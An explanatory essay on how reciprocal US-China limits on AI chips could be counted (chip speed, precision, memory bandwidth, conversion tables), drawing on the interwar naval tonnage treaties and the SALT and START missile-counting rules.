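# Counting units for verifiable limits on AI chips

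## Why a limit on AI chips needs a common unit

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It does thousands of calculations at once, mostly to multiply large tables of numbers. Developers of large models connect many chips into a cluster that works on a single job. Because large models need large clusters, some proposals for governing AI call for a reciprocal limit, in which two states each agree to limit their AI chips on condition that the other does too. But chips vary greatly by make and year, and one cluster of 100,000 chips can be more than ten times as fast as another of the same size. A reciprocal limit therefore needs a counting unit, a common measure that lets the parties add up different chips and compare the total with the limit.

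By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had not announced any agreed limit on AI hardware. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Donald Trump told reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a day later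 that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI at a press briefing but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments are in open dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's view that this competition goes on regardless.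 The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

### How to measure a chip

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers that may have a fractional part. Multiplying two lists of 1,000 numbers item by item and adding up the results takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, or 1,999 FLOP.

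FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed, while FLOP is a count of operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that much of the policy literature uses as its yardstick, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would take about 17 minutes to finish a job of 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) FLOP. The two quantities are easy to confuse because chip makers write "FLOPS" for the speed, and if a treaty's drafters confused them, the treaty would limit the wrong quantity.

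The "16-bit" in that figure is the precision, or bit length, which is the number of bits that represent each number in the calculation. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them in the same time. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Developers have found that much AI work tolerates the lower precision. *NVIDIA B200*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that leading open models now come in 4-bit versions whose accuracy is hard to distinguish from that of 8-bit versions.

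No real job runs at a chip's advertised peak speed for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed that a real workload achieves. For example, an H100 that completes 400 trillion useful 16-bit operations per second is at about 40% utilisation.

Chips wait partly because of limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. A chat model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read essentially all of the parameters to produce each word or piece of a word for a single user. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read the model at most about 48 times a second, and faster arithmetic would not raise that limit. Operators can serve many users with each read of the model, and arithmetic speed then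 starts to matter again. The figure that best describes a chip therefore depends on how its owner uses it.

### One cap, four generations of chip

Suppose each party may hold 100,000 AI chips and fills its allowance with a single Nvidia model. That model could be the A100, which dates from 2020, one of its successors, the H100 or the B200, or the newest, Rubin, which Nvidia describes as in full production.

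The speeds have to come from the maker's data sheets, and these contain a trap. Many of the printed figures carry a star, and the footnote in an early H100 data sheet, NVIDIA (2024), explains it: the starred speeds assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern, and without it they fall by half. For the A100, Nvidia's *a100 datasheet* prints both values, 312 and 624 trillion FLOP/s. The H100's 1,979 is a starred figure. So is the 36,000 trillion that Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives for a board of eight B200s. Rubin's 4,000 is not. Halving where necessary puts all four chips on the same footing:

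| Chip | 16-bit speed of one chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed of 100,000 chips (FLOP/s) | Multiple of the A100 total | Memory bandwidth of one chip (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 990 | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 | 3.35 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 7.2 | 8 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 12.8 | 19.2 |

All four rows comply with the cap, and the last has almost thirteen times the capacity of the first. A project doesn't have to be enormous to exceed an older allowance. Nvidia is working with a Japanese company on a cluster of 27,500 Rubins, which would be faster at 16-bit precision than 100,000 H100s.

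The obvious fix is to cap total speed and let each party choose its own chips. That requires an exchange rate between chips, and the rate depends on which specification the negotiators use. One Rubin is worth 4.0 H100s by 16-bit speed, 5.7 by memory bandwidth and 8.8 by 8-bit speed. Overlooking the asterisk on the H100's 16-bit figure would reduce the first ratio to 2.0. Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits but 3.9 times as fast at both 8 and 4 bits, which shows that its designers concentrated on lower-precision speed.

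An H100 is worth 3.2 A100s by 16-bit speed and 1.6 by memory bandwidth, but performance on actual jobs gives other rates. Nvidia projected gains of up to 4 times for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and up to 30 times for running a chatbot with 530 billion parameters. These are a seller's best cases, and the H100 clusters in them also had faster networks, so they are poor evidence of what one chip is worth by itself. They do show how much the rate can differ between training a model and running a chatbot.

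Candidates for a common unit already exist. US export controls use total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by its bit length, and several draft agreements on AI convert every chip into H100-equivalents.

Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia counts 12 separate chips, including memory, in what it sells as one Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip). By that count, a cap of 100,000 chips would allow about 8,300 Rubin GPUs. Published specifications can also change. Nvidia's preliminary specifications gave Rubin a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, but the company now lists 19.2, which is about an eighth lower. An agreement that had copied the earlier figure into an annex would now be wrong.

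### Stock, flow and use

The example so far assumes that the parties limit the chips they hold. They could also limit the chips they acquire, or what they do with them.

A limit on the stock covers the chips a party has on a given day, which indicate how much computing it could use if it decided to. A limit on the flow covers the new chips a party makes or buys in a year, from which the other side can judge how quickly that capacity could change. A limit on use covers the computing actually done, in FLOP, and serves a narrower purpose, such as checking whether anyone has trained a model with more than an agreed amount of computing.

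A party can stay well within one of these limits while far exceeding another. For example, if it holds 100,000 A100s and replaces 20,000 of them with Rubins each year, its number of chips stays the same, but the total 16-bit speed of its stock more than triples after the first year. A limit on yearly purchases would have caught this if it were measured in capacity rather than number of chips.

A cap on the stock of chips limits how soon a party can finish a training run of a given size, but does little to stop a party that is willing to wait. At 40% utilisation, a full allowance of H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, all of which could go into training one model. The same number of A100s would take about 285 days. A cap on stock also does not distinguish between purposes, since the same cluster can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A cap on use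 deals with both problems, but it requires the other side to verify what the machines did, rather than only what is in the building.

A limit also depends on whose stock the chips count toward. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The US restrictions of November 2026 target both routes, so the forecast may already be out of date. Even so, a limit on chips within any party's borders would leave out those it rents abroad, and a limit on declared chips would leave out those it smuggled in and did not declare.

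### Four tests for a counting unit

States have had to pick counting units for many things before AI chips, and four questions are worth asking of any of them:

1. Relevance: does the unit track what the parties care about?
2. Checking: can the other side establish the number for itself?
3. New designs: does the unit still work when someone builds an item that the negotiators did not foresee?
4. Revision: can the parties correct the unit without reopening the whole deal?

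A plain count of chips is the easiest unit to check. Once the treaty defines a chip, an inspector with access to the hall can count them. Nvidia's standard Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, and its reference design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000. The count fails on relevance, by the factor of thirteen shown in the table. It does even worse on new designs, because it gives each party a reason to replace every old chip with the fastest one available, and gives chip makers a reason to pack more into whatever the treaty defines as one chip. The parties could lower the permitted number every year to compensate, but they would have to negotiate each reduction.

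Total 16-bit speed is more relevant, at least to a party worried that the other will train a very large model. (A party worried about millions of copies of a finished model running at once might care more about memory bandwidth.) But total speed is harder to check, because an inspector can't tell a chip's speed by looking at it. The inspector has to identify the chip model and then either trust the maker's data sheet or test the chip. That may be acceptable for Nvidia's chips, which are sold publicly with published specifications, but it is much less so for a chip that one party designs and makes for its own use.

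New designs can also weaken a cap that counts only 16-bit speed. Suppose such a cap had been set at the speed of 100,000 B200s when the B200 was the best chip on the market. A party with that many B200s could now replace them with 56,250 Rubins and stay exactly at its limit. Its 8-bit speed would go up 2.2 times, but the count would not change. This could happen without bad faith. Nvidia already had commercial reasons to improve short-number arithmetic, and a treaty that counted only 16-bit operations would have given it another reason to do so.

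How much such a drift matters depends on the fourth question. If the treaty fixes 16-bit speed as the measure, both governments have to amend the treaty to change it, and the one that gained from the drift has little reason to agree. If the treaty sets only the ceiling and leaves the value of each chip to a conversion table, which lists how many units each type of chip counts as, a joint technical body can add Rubin when it appears and correct the entry when Nvidia changes its specifications. The governments then dispute who sits on that body and what value a new chip has while its members disagree.

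## Warships counted by tonnage: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Navies faced a similar problem a century ago. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington to stop a race in battleship building between the United States, Britain and Japan. Britain had won the previous race, against Germany, but the First World War had left it nearly bankrupt. France and Italy also attended, and in February 1922 all five countries signed a treaty that capped each navy's capital ships (its battleships and battlecruisers), counted in tons.

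### Which ton?

A ship's displacement is its weight, which equals the weight of the water its hull pushes aside. This weight changes with what is on board. According to *Naval Measurements*, an article on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, navies could quote "full" displacement, with everything loaded; "normal" displacement, with about two-thirds of the fuel and ammunition; or "light" displacement, which for a warship is often around 75% of the full figure. Two governments could therefore give weights for the same ship that differed by about a quarter.

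Fuel caused the most trouble in defining tonnage. The obvious measure would have included some fraction of a ship's fuel and stores. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italy's only had to cross the Mediterranean. Suppose two cruisers each weigh 12,000 tons with full tanks, but one carries 3,000 tons of fuel and the other 1,000. A unit that counts fuel rates them as equal, although the short-range ship has 2,000 tons more for guns, armour and engines.

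The compromise was a new quantity, standard displacement. The treaty defines it as the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). That includes weapons, ammunition, provisions, the crew's fresh water and all stores "intended to be carried in war", but not fuel or reserve feed water, the spare water for the boilers. The treaty also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds, slightly more than a metric ton. No ship sailed with full magazines and empty tanks, so standard displacement was always a calculated figure. It also depended partly on what a navy said it intended to carry.

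Existing ships kept the tonnage rating their own navies had given them, so the first totals combined five national definitions of the ton. Only new ships were measured by the common standard. The London treaty of 1930 later applied that standard to every fighting ship.

### Why a total was not enough

The treaty set these limits on capital ships and aircraft carriers:

| Power | Capital ships, total (tons) | Ratio | Number of 35,000-ton ships this allows | Aircraft carriers, total (tons) |
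|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 | 60,000 |

The ratio was a political bargain. Japan's planners had calculated that they needed 70% of American naval strength to win a war in the western Pacific. Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of that region. Japan's economic output was only 18% of America's, according to Naval Gazing, so the ratio was generous to Japan by that measure.

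The treaty counted a ton of old battleship the same as a ton of new battleship, so the delegates also negotiated over the newest ships individually. Hughes had proposed that each of the three largest navies keep a single battleship designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Japan refused to scrap its second, the *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. To restore the balance, the Americans were allowed to finish two more of theirs and the British to build two. That left the British with 558,950 tons of listed ships, well over their total under the treaty. The totals limited replacement, and the navies would reach them as old ships retired.

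No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. If only total tonnage had been limited, Japan could have used its 315,000 tons to build seven ships of 45,000 tons, each with heavier guns and thicker armour than any 35,000-ton rival. The other navies would have had to build similar ships, and the arms race would have continued within the totals. Guns needed their own limit because tonnage doesn't measure calibre. The fourth column of the table shows how many ships each navy could have if it built them all to the 35,000-ton limit.

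A navy could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and lay the new ship's keel after 17, but with a few exceptions no navy could lay a keel before November 1931. A navy had to make a retired ship unfit for war within six months by removing its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and either its side armour or its engines. It had 18 months to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

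Carriers were so new that the treaty classed every existing one as experimental and let its owner replace it at any age. The treaty limited carriers to 27,000 tons, with an exception for two of up to 33,000, and barred them from carrying guns above 8 inches. Without the gun limit, a navy could have put a flight deck on a battleship and called it a carrier. The treaty also required a conference after eight years to consider what changes technical developments had made necessary.

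### Cruisers built to the limit

*Treaty Cruiser*, a GlobalSecurity page, recounts that the United States had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of smaller surface warships. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire. It had also tried and failed to get submarines abolished, and according to a 1922 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, it said it could accept no limit on cruiser numbers while submarines existed. So the treaty capped only the size of these smaller ships, at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and anything above either figure was a capital ship.

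A cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns used up none of a navy's allowance, while a slightly larger one broke the treaty. So every major navy built cruisers right up to these limits, much as Nvidia later designed chips to fall just under American export thresholds. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) describes such cruisers as a type that no navy could do without, although the war had given European navies no reason to want it.

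A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the totals to cruisers and failed. France and Italy declined to attend, and relations between Britain and the United States reached a low point afterwards, according to Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on naval limitation. Agreement came in London in 1930. The text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets totals for three of the five powers, in tons:

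| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The table divides cruisers by gun size because Britain and the United States wanted different fleets. Britain took more tonnage in light cruisers, and the United States took more in heavy ones. The United States could have up to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Across all four categories, Japan got just under 70% of the American tonnage, close to the 70% share it had sought and failed to get for capital ships in 1922.

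The treaty set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. For each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. A ton of heavy cruiser thus counted as about one and a half tons of light cruiser. Navies could also transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers one for one, up to 10% of the total allowed in the receiving category.

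The drafters also closed a gap in the 1922 definition of a carrier, which covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers had counted against no total. The new definition covered carriers of any size. The treaty gave submarines their own version of standard displacement, which also left out ballast water, lubricating oil and fresh water. It set an age at which ships in each class could be replaced, from 12 years for some small surface ships to 20 for newer cruisers. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and retired nine more capital ships, though the navies kept a few of these, largely disarmed, for training. According to the treaty lists, this left the three big navies with 15, 15 and 9 capital ships.

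France and Italy stayed out of the new totals. The treaty had an escalator clause in case an outsider built warships that threatened a party. That party could raise its own tonnage after giving notice and reasons, and the other two parties could then raise theirs in proportion.

### Ships heavier than their papers

Tonnage limits led designers to save weight, and American shipbuilders called their treaty cruisers "tin clads". One easier way to save tonnage was to argue about which weights counted toward a ship's total.

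The US Navy converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into carriers under the 33,000-ton exception, but could not make them good carriers at that weight. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing capital ships and carriers for protection against aircraft and submarines. The Americans decided, on a contestable reading of the text, that this allowance also covered their conversions. For nearly their whole careers the two ships were officially listed at 33,000 tons, with an asterisk, but displaced 36,000, openly exceeding the listed figure by 9%.

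The design of Japan's cruiser *Nachi* was already at the 10,000-ton limit when the naval staff added torpedo tubes and extra living quarters, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site. The staff went ahead even though they had calculated that the changes would add 500 metric tons. On trials the ship was 12% heavier than designed, which implies a standard displacement of about 11,250 tons. Some of the excess was deliberate and some came from poor weight control, but Japan declared the ship compliant. Italy's *Gorizia* was heavier still, at 11,683 tons against the same limit, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Volunteers edit Military Wiki, so it is a weak source for such a precise figure.

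The phrase about stores "intended to be carried in war" was another loophole. In a comment under Naval Gazing's article, a reader claims that the United States kept half the ammunition space in one cruiser class out of the count by booking it as an emergency reserve. He cites no document, but the definition left room for such a practice, because an outsider can measure a magazine without knowing how many shells its owner intends to put in it.

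### Checking without inspectors

The treaties relied on declarations, and none of them gave a party the right to board or measure another's ships. Under the 1922 treaty, each navy told the others when it laid down and completed a replacement ship, and gave the ship's standard displacement, its length and beam (width) at the waterline, and its mean draft (how deep it sits in the water).

A rival who knows those dimensions can make a rough check and tell at once if the declared weight is absurd. A long ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet. If a cruiser is 600 feet long and 65 feet wide with a draft of 18 feet, and its hull fills half of a box of that size, it displaces 351,000 cubic feet of water and so weighs about 10,000 tons.

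Smaller false declarations are much harder to detect. An extra 1,250 tons, roughly *Nachi*'s excess, would make this hull sit only about a foot and a half deeper. Fuel and feed water have a larger effect. The difference between *Gorizia*'s standard and full-load figures is about 2,600 tons, which would lower the same hull by more than three feet. An observer on the quay therefore can't tell whether a ship sits low because of excess steel or full tanks. Excluding fuel and feed water made the unit fair between navies but also made it hard to observe. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could misreport the draft and hide perhaps 30% excess weight before the cheating became obvious.

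Intelligence filled some of the gap. According to Munson, a US Navy officer, American naval attachés in Tokyo at the time of the 1921 conference relied heavily on open sources such as the press and Japanese naval journals. This was a reasonable way to track how many battleships Japan had, because a battleship takes years to build and is difficult to hide. The number of large ships, and with it most of the total tonnage, was therefore far easier to check than the weight of any one ship.

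### How it ended

The 1922 treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and to continue after that unless a power gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. When the powers met in London a year later, Japan asked for the same upper limit for all three big navies. *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (Davis, 1936) gives the American delegation's answer that Japan had a right to equal security, but its needs were smaller and it was less exposed, so equal fleets would have made it superior. Japan walked out after a few weeks. Davis was defending his own treaty before the Senate, but he didn't put all the blame on Japan. He said Britain and the United States were the only powers at the conference that had been willing to renew the old limits and ratios.

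The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty with no national totals. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that it still limited single ships and required much fuller declarations. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and send detailed particulars of each ship, including its designed speed and its guns, at least four months before laying the keel. Having learned from the treaty cruisers, the drafters also barred new cruisers over 8,000 tons and new capital ships of the main class under 17,500 tons until 1943. This left a wide gap between the two classes where there had been a single cutoff.

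The treaty's lower gun limit of 14 inches lasted barely a year, because it depended on Japan and Italy accepting it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the US Navy chose 16-inch guns for its next two battleships, according to a newspaper report in U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937). With Japan outside the treaty system, the other navies had to rely on rumours about its plans. The same report includes rumours from Washington that Japan was planning 45,000-ton ships with 18-inch guns, which the Japanese press denied.

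According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, France openly exceeded its tonnage allowance and dismissed British protests. It began another 35,000-ton ship in December 1936, less than three weeks before the tonnage totals lapsed. Britain formally denounced what was left of the treaties in September 1939, when it was at war with Germany.

Writers still disagree about whether the treaties succeeded. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* quotes one analyst who compares naval limitation to Prohibition, as a "noble experiment" that failed. According to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), the historian John Jordan makes a strong case in *Warships After Washington* that the 1922 treaty achieved its limited aims. Naval Gazing (2019) accepts that there was extensive cheating but considers it unfair to call the system ineffective.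 Hall's thesis and Davis's testimony both point to political reasons for the system's end, namely the threat from Japan and Germany and the refusal to renew the ratios. The tonnages fit that explanation. If all twelve of Japan's permitted heavy cruisers had been as overweight as *Nachi*, the excess would have been about 15,000 tons, far less than the 210,000 tons Japan would have gained from parity with the United States in capital ships alone.

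## Missiles, warheads and tanks counted by declared type

Navies in the 1920s could count a rival's battleships but could not weigh them. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear missiles half a century later. Satellites could photograph silos under construction and missile submarines leaving the shipyard, but they couldn't show how many warheads were under the cover at a missile's tip. The first agreement to limit these weapons, the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, therefore limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes), not warheads.

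Launcher counts soon became a poor measure of nuclear strength. The United States had not added a strategic missile since 1967, when it had 1,054 land-based missiles (ICBMs) and 656 on submarines (SLBMs), according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. But it was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each be aimed at a separate target, so its warheads multiplied without any increase in launchers.

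### One test counts for the whole type

The next treaty, SALT II, was ready for signature in June 1979. It allowed each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. To check the 1,320 limit, each side had to know which of the other's silos held missiles with MIRVs.

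The negotiators solved this with a counting rule, which sets how many units each item of a given type counts for, whatever its true state. If any missile of a type had flown a test with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (The American Presidency Project) extended the rule to launchers "of the types developed and tested" for such missiles. A flight test is much easier to observe than the inside of a silo because the missile flies thousands of kilometres and the other side's radars can track the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

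The two sides also applied the rule at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, where single-warhead missiles stood in silos that looked much like those of MIRVed missiles nearby. They agreed to count every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed, according to the annotated text in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In the data the parties agreed for November 1978, also hosted by FAS, 1,046 of the 1,710 American missile launchers were for MIRVed missiles, compared with 704 of the 2,348 Soviet ones.

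SALT II barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile than it had already tested on that type, but it didn't limit the total number of warheads. The ceiling for a type could be far above the number deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. Under the tested limit, its 550 Minuteman IIIs could have carried 3,850 warheads, but they carried at most 1,650. The United States removed this gap by separately promising not to test or deploy the missile with more than three.

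The drafters also foresaw that a missile could cheat a test by performing the manoeuvres to aim and release ten warheads but releasing only four, which would prepare it to carry ten. From May 1979, each such manoeuvre counted toward the missile's ceiling, whether or not the missile released a warhead. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

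### START I: a number for every missile

The START I treaty of July 1991 made the warhead its main counting unit. Each side could have 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, with at most 4,900 of them on missiles. The treaty didn't try to find out what each missile really carried. A memorandum attached to it gave each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and the parties multiplied that number by the missiles deployed. The memorandum was thus a conversion table. These are some of its entries, with deployments as of September 1990 from FAS (1991):

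| Type | Deployed | Warheads counted for each | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Trident I (US, submarine) | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-25 (Soviet, mobile) | 288 | 1 | 288 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet, submarine) | 224 | 3 | 672 |
| B-52 with cruise missiles (US) | 189 | 10 or 12 | 1,968 |
| B-52 without cruise missiles (US) | 290 | 1 | 290 |

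START I discounted the warheads carried by bombers. According to the treaty text, FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although each could be equipped for up to 20. Any further bombers counted as the number of warheads they were actually equipped to carry. The first 180 Soviet bombers with such missiles counted as eight warheads each, although each could be equipped for up to 16. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could hold. The usual argument for the discount was that bombers are less suited than missiles to a surprise attack, because they take hours to reach their targets, can be recalled and have to get past air defences.

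The treaty undercounted the weapons that B-52s with cruise missiles could carry. It counted the first 150 of these 189 bombers as 10 warheads each and the other 39 as 12 each, for a total of 1,968. If the first 150 were equipped like the rest, the fleet could carry 2,268 cruise missiles. If the first 150 were equipped for the permitted 20 each, it could carry 3,468. The count therefore left out between 300 and 1,500 weapons, as both governments knew when they signed.

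The treaty banned a party from deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number in the table, and it gave the other side the right to inspect deployed missiles to check this. A missile that carried fewer still counted as the full number. The missile total could therefore be higher than the true number but not lower, whereas the bomber total could be well below the true number.

### Throw-weight as a measure of capability

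American negotiators also worried about how much the Soviet missiles could lift. A large missile with few warheads has room for more, and its owner could add them quickly if the treaty collapsed. Throw-weight, roughly the payload that a missile can lift, measures that potential. The choice of unit made a great difference to how the two sides compared in September 1990:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet total as a multiple of the American |
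|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles | 1,672 | 2,338 | 1.4 |
| Warheads counted on them | 8,210 | 9,416 | 1.15 |
| Throw-weight (metric tons) | 2,361 | 6,626 | 2.8 |

START I capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 metric tons. The Soviet Union had to cut its total by 46%, while the United States could have increased its own by half. The treaty limited warheads separately, so the two sides didn't have to agree how many warheads a ton of throw-weight was worth. Throw-weight only partly measures capability. It leaves out accuracy, for example, which matters more than weight in an attack on a small, hardened target such as a silo.

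The parties could not weigh a missile directly, so they took its throw-weight from flight tests. Under FAS's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight*, each missile type counted at the greatest throw-weight recorded in any of its tests. For a missile that releases several warheads, that figure included the whole final stage and the fuel left in it when it released the first warhead.

A party could have understated a new missile's throw-weight by testing it with a light load, so the protocol also required the party that built the missile to calculate the greatest load it could carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 for a submarine-launched missile. The missile's official throw-weight could not be lower than the result. The party used its own methods for the calculation, but the protocol fixed the assumptions, such as full fuel tanks and a spherical Earth that does not rotate.

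To let the other side check the result, each party had to broadcast its missiles' in-flight measurements without encryption or jamming, except in a few tests a year, and hand over the recordings. It also had to provide acceleration profiles, according to a 1991 State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. These are useful because a rocket of known thrust accelerates more slowly under a heavier load. Otherwise, the protocol relied on national technical means, a state's own remote ways of checking another state, such as satellites and radars.

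### New missiles, and missiles with fewer warheads

A party could try to evade the table by changing a missile and still declaring it as the old type. SALT II had treated an ICBM as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5%, with exceptions for missiles that carried a smaller load. It allowed each side only one new type. START I allowed more new types but kept numerical tests for them. Under the treaty's definitions, hosted by FAS, a missile was new if it differed from an existing type by 10% in launch weight or length, for example, or by 5% in the diameter of the first stage. A change in the number of stages or the kind of fuel also made a missile new. An existing type could not gain more than 21% in throw-weight.

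A new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. This again left the owner free to test with fewer than the missile could carry, so the drafters added a minimum. They took 40% of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, and rounded down. If a missile had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle weighed 150 kilograms, they divided 800 by 150 to get 5.3, so the missile counted as at least five warheads even if it had flown with only two.

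The 40% rule assumed a familiar design for the missile's front end. If a party built a front end of a fundamentally new design, a joint commission of the two countries had to agree on whether the rule applied. Until it did, the missile counted as carrying the number of warheads it had been tested with. Each side could have no more than two such types. The same commission handled disputes over throw-weight, and the owner's declared value stood in the meantime. This meant a missile still had a value during a dispute, but it favoured the owner. The commission could also agree to change the throw-weight protocol without a formal treaty amendment, as long as the changes didn't affect either side's substantive rights.

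Russia declared its Bulava submarine missile at six warheads and 1,150 kilograms of throw-weight, a figure still to be confirmed in flight tests, according to *Bulava has six warheads* (2006). The R-29RM, an older Russian submarine missile, counted as only four warheads, although its throw-weight was 2,800 kilograms, more than twice the Bulava's.

A party that took warheads off its missiles sometimes wanted to lower their number in the table, but it could later put the warheads back. START I let each side remove up to 1,250 warheads from the count, and no more than four from any one missile. For most types, if the cut was more than two, the owner had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one, so that no empty places remained. An ICBM base could not hold missiles of the same type that counted as different numbers of warheads. The Soviet SS-N-18 in the table above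 counted as three warheads under this rule, although it had flown with seven. The United States also used the rule, and by January 2009 its Trident I missiles counted as six warheads each instead of eight, and its 550 Minuteman IIIs counted as 1,250 in total instead of 1,650, according to State Department data.

### New START: counting what is there

START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, came into force in February 2011. New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers (Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). For missiles, it counted the warheads actually on them. START I had counted eight warheads for every American Trident II, so the 336 missiles of 2009 counted as 2,688 warheads even if some carried fewer. Under New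 START, taking a warhead off a missile lowered the count by one, and putting it back raised it again.

A count of this kind needs inspectors, and New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the hosts told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the reentry vehicles covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were made. The inspectors saw only a small sample of the missiles, but the hosts didn't know in advance which missile they would choose. Inspectors might sample AI chips in a similar way.

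New START allowed the United States to put conventional warheads on its ballistic missiles but counted them toward the nuclear limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). Counting warheads regardless of what was in them made the total easier to check, because nobody had to prove what was inside a given reentry vehicle.

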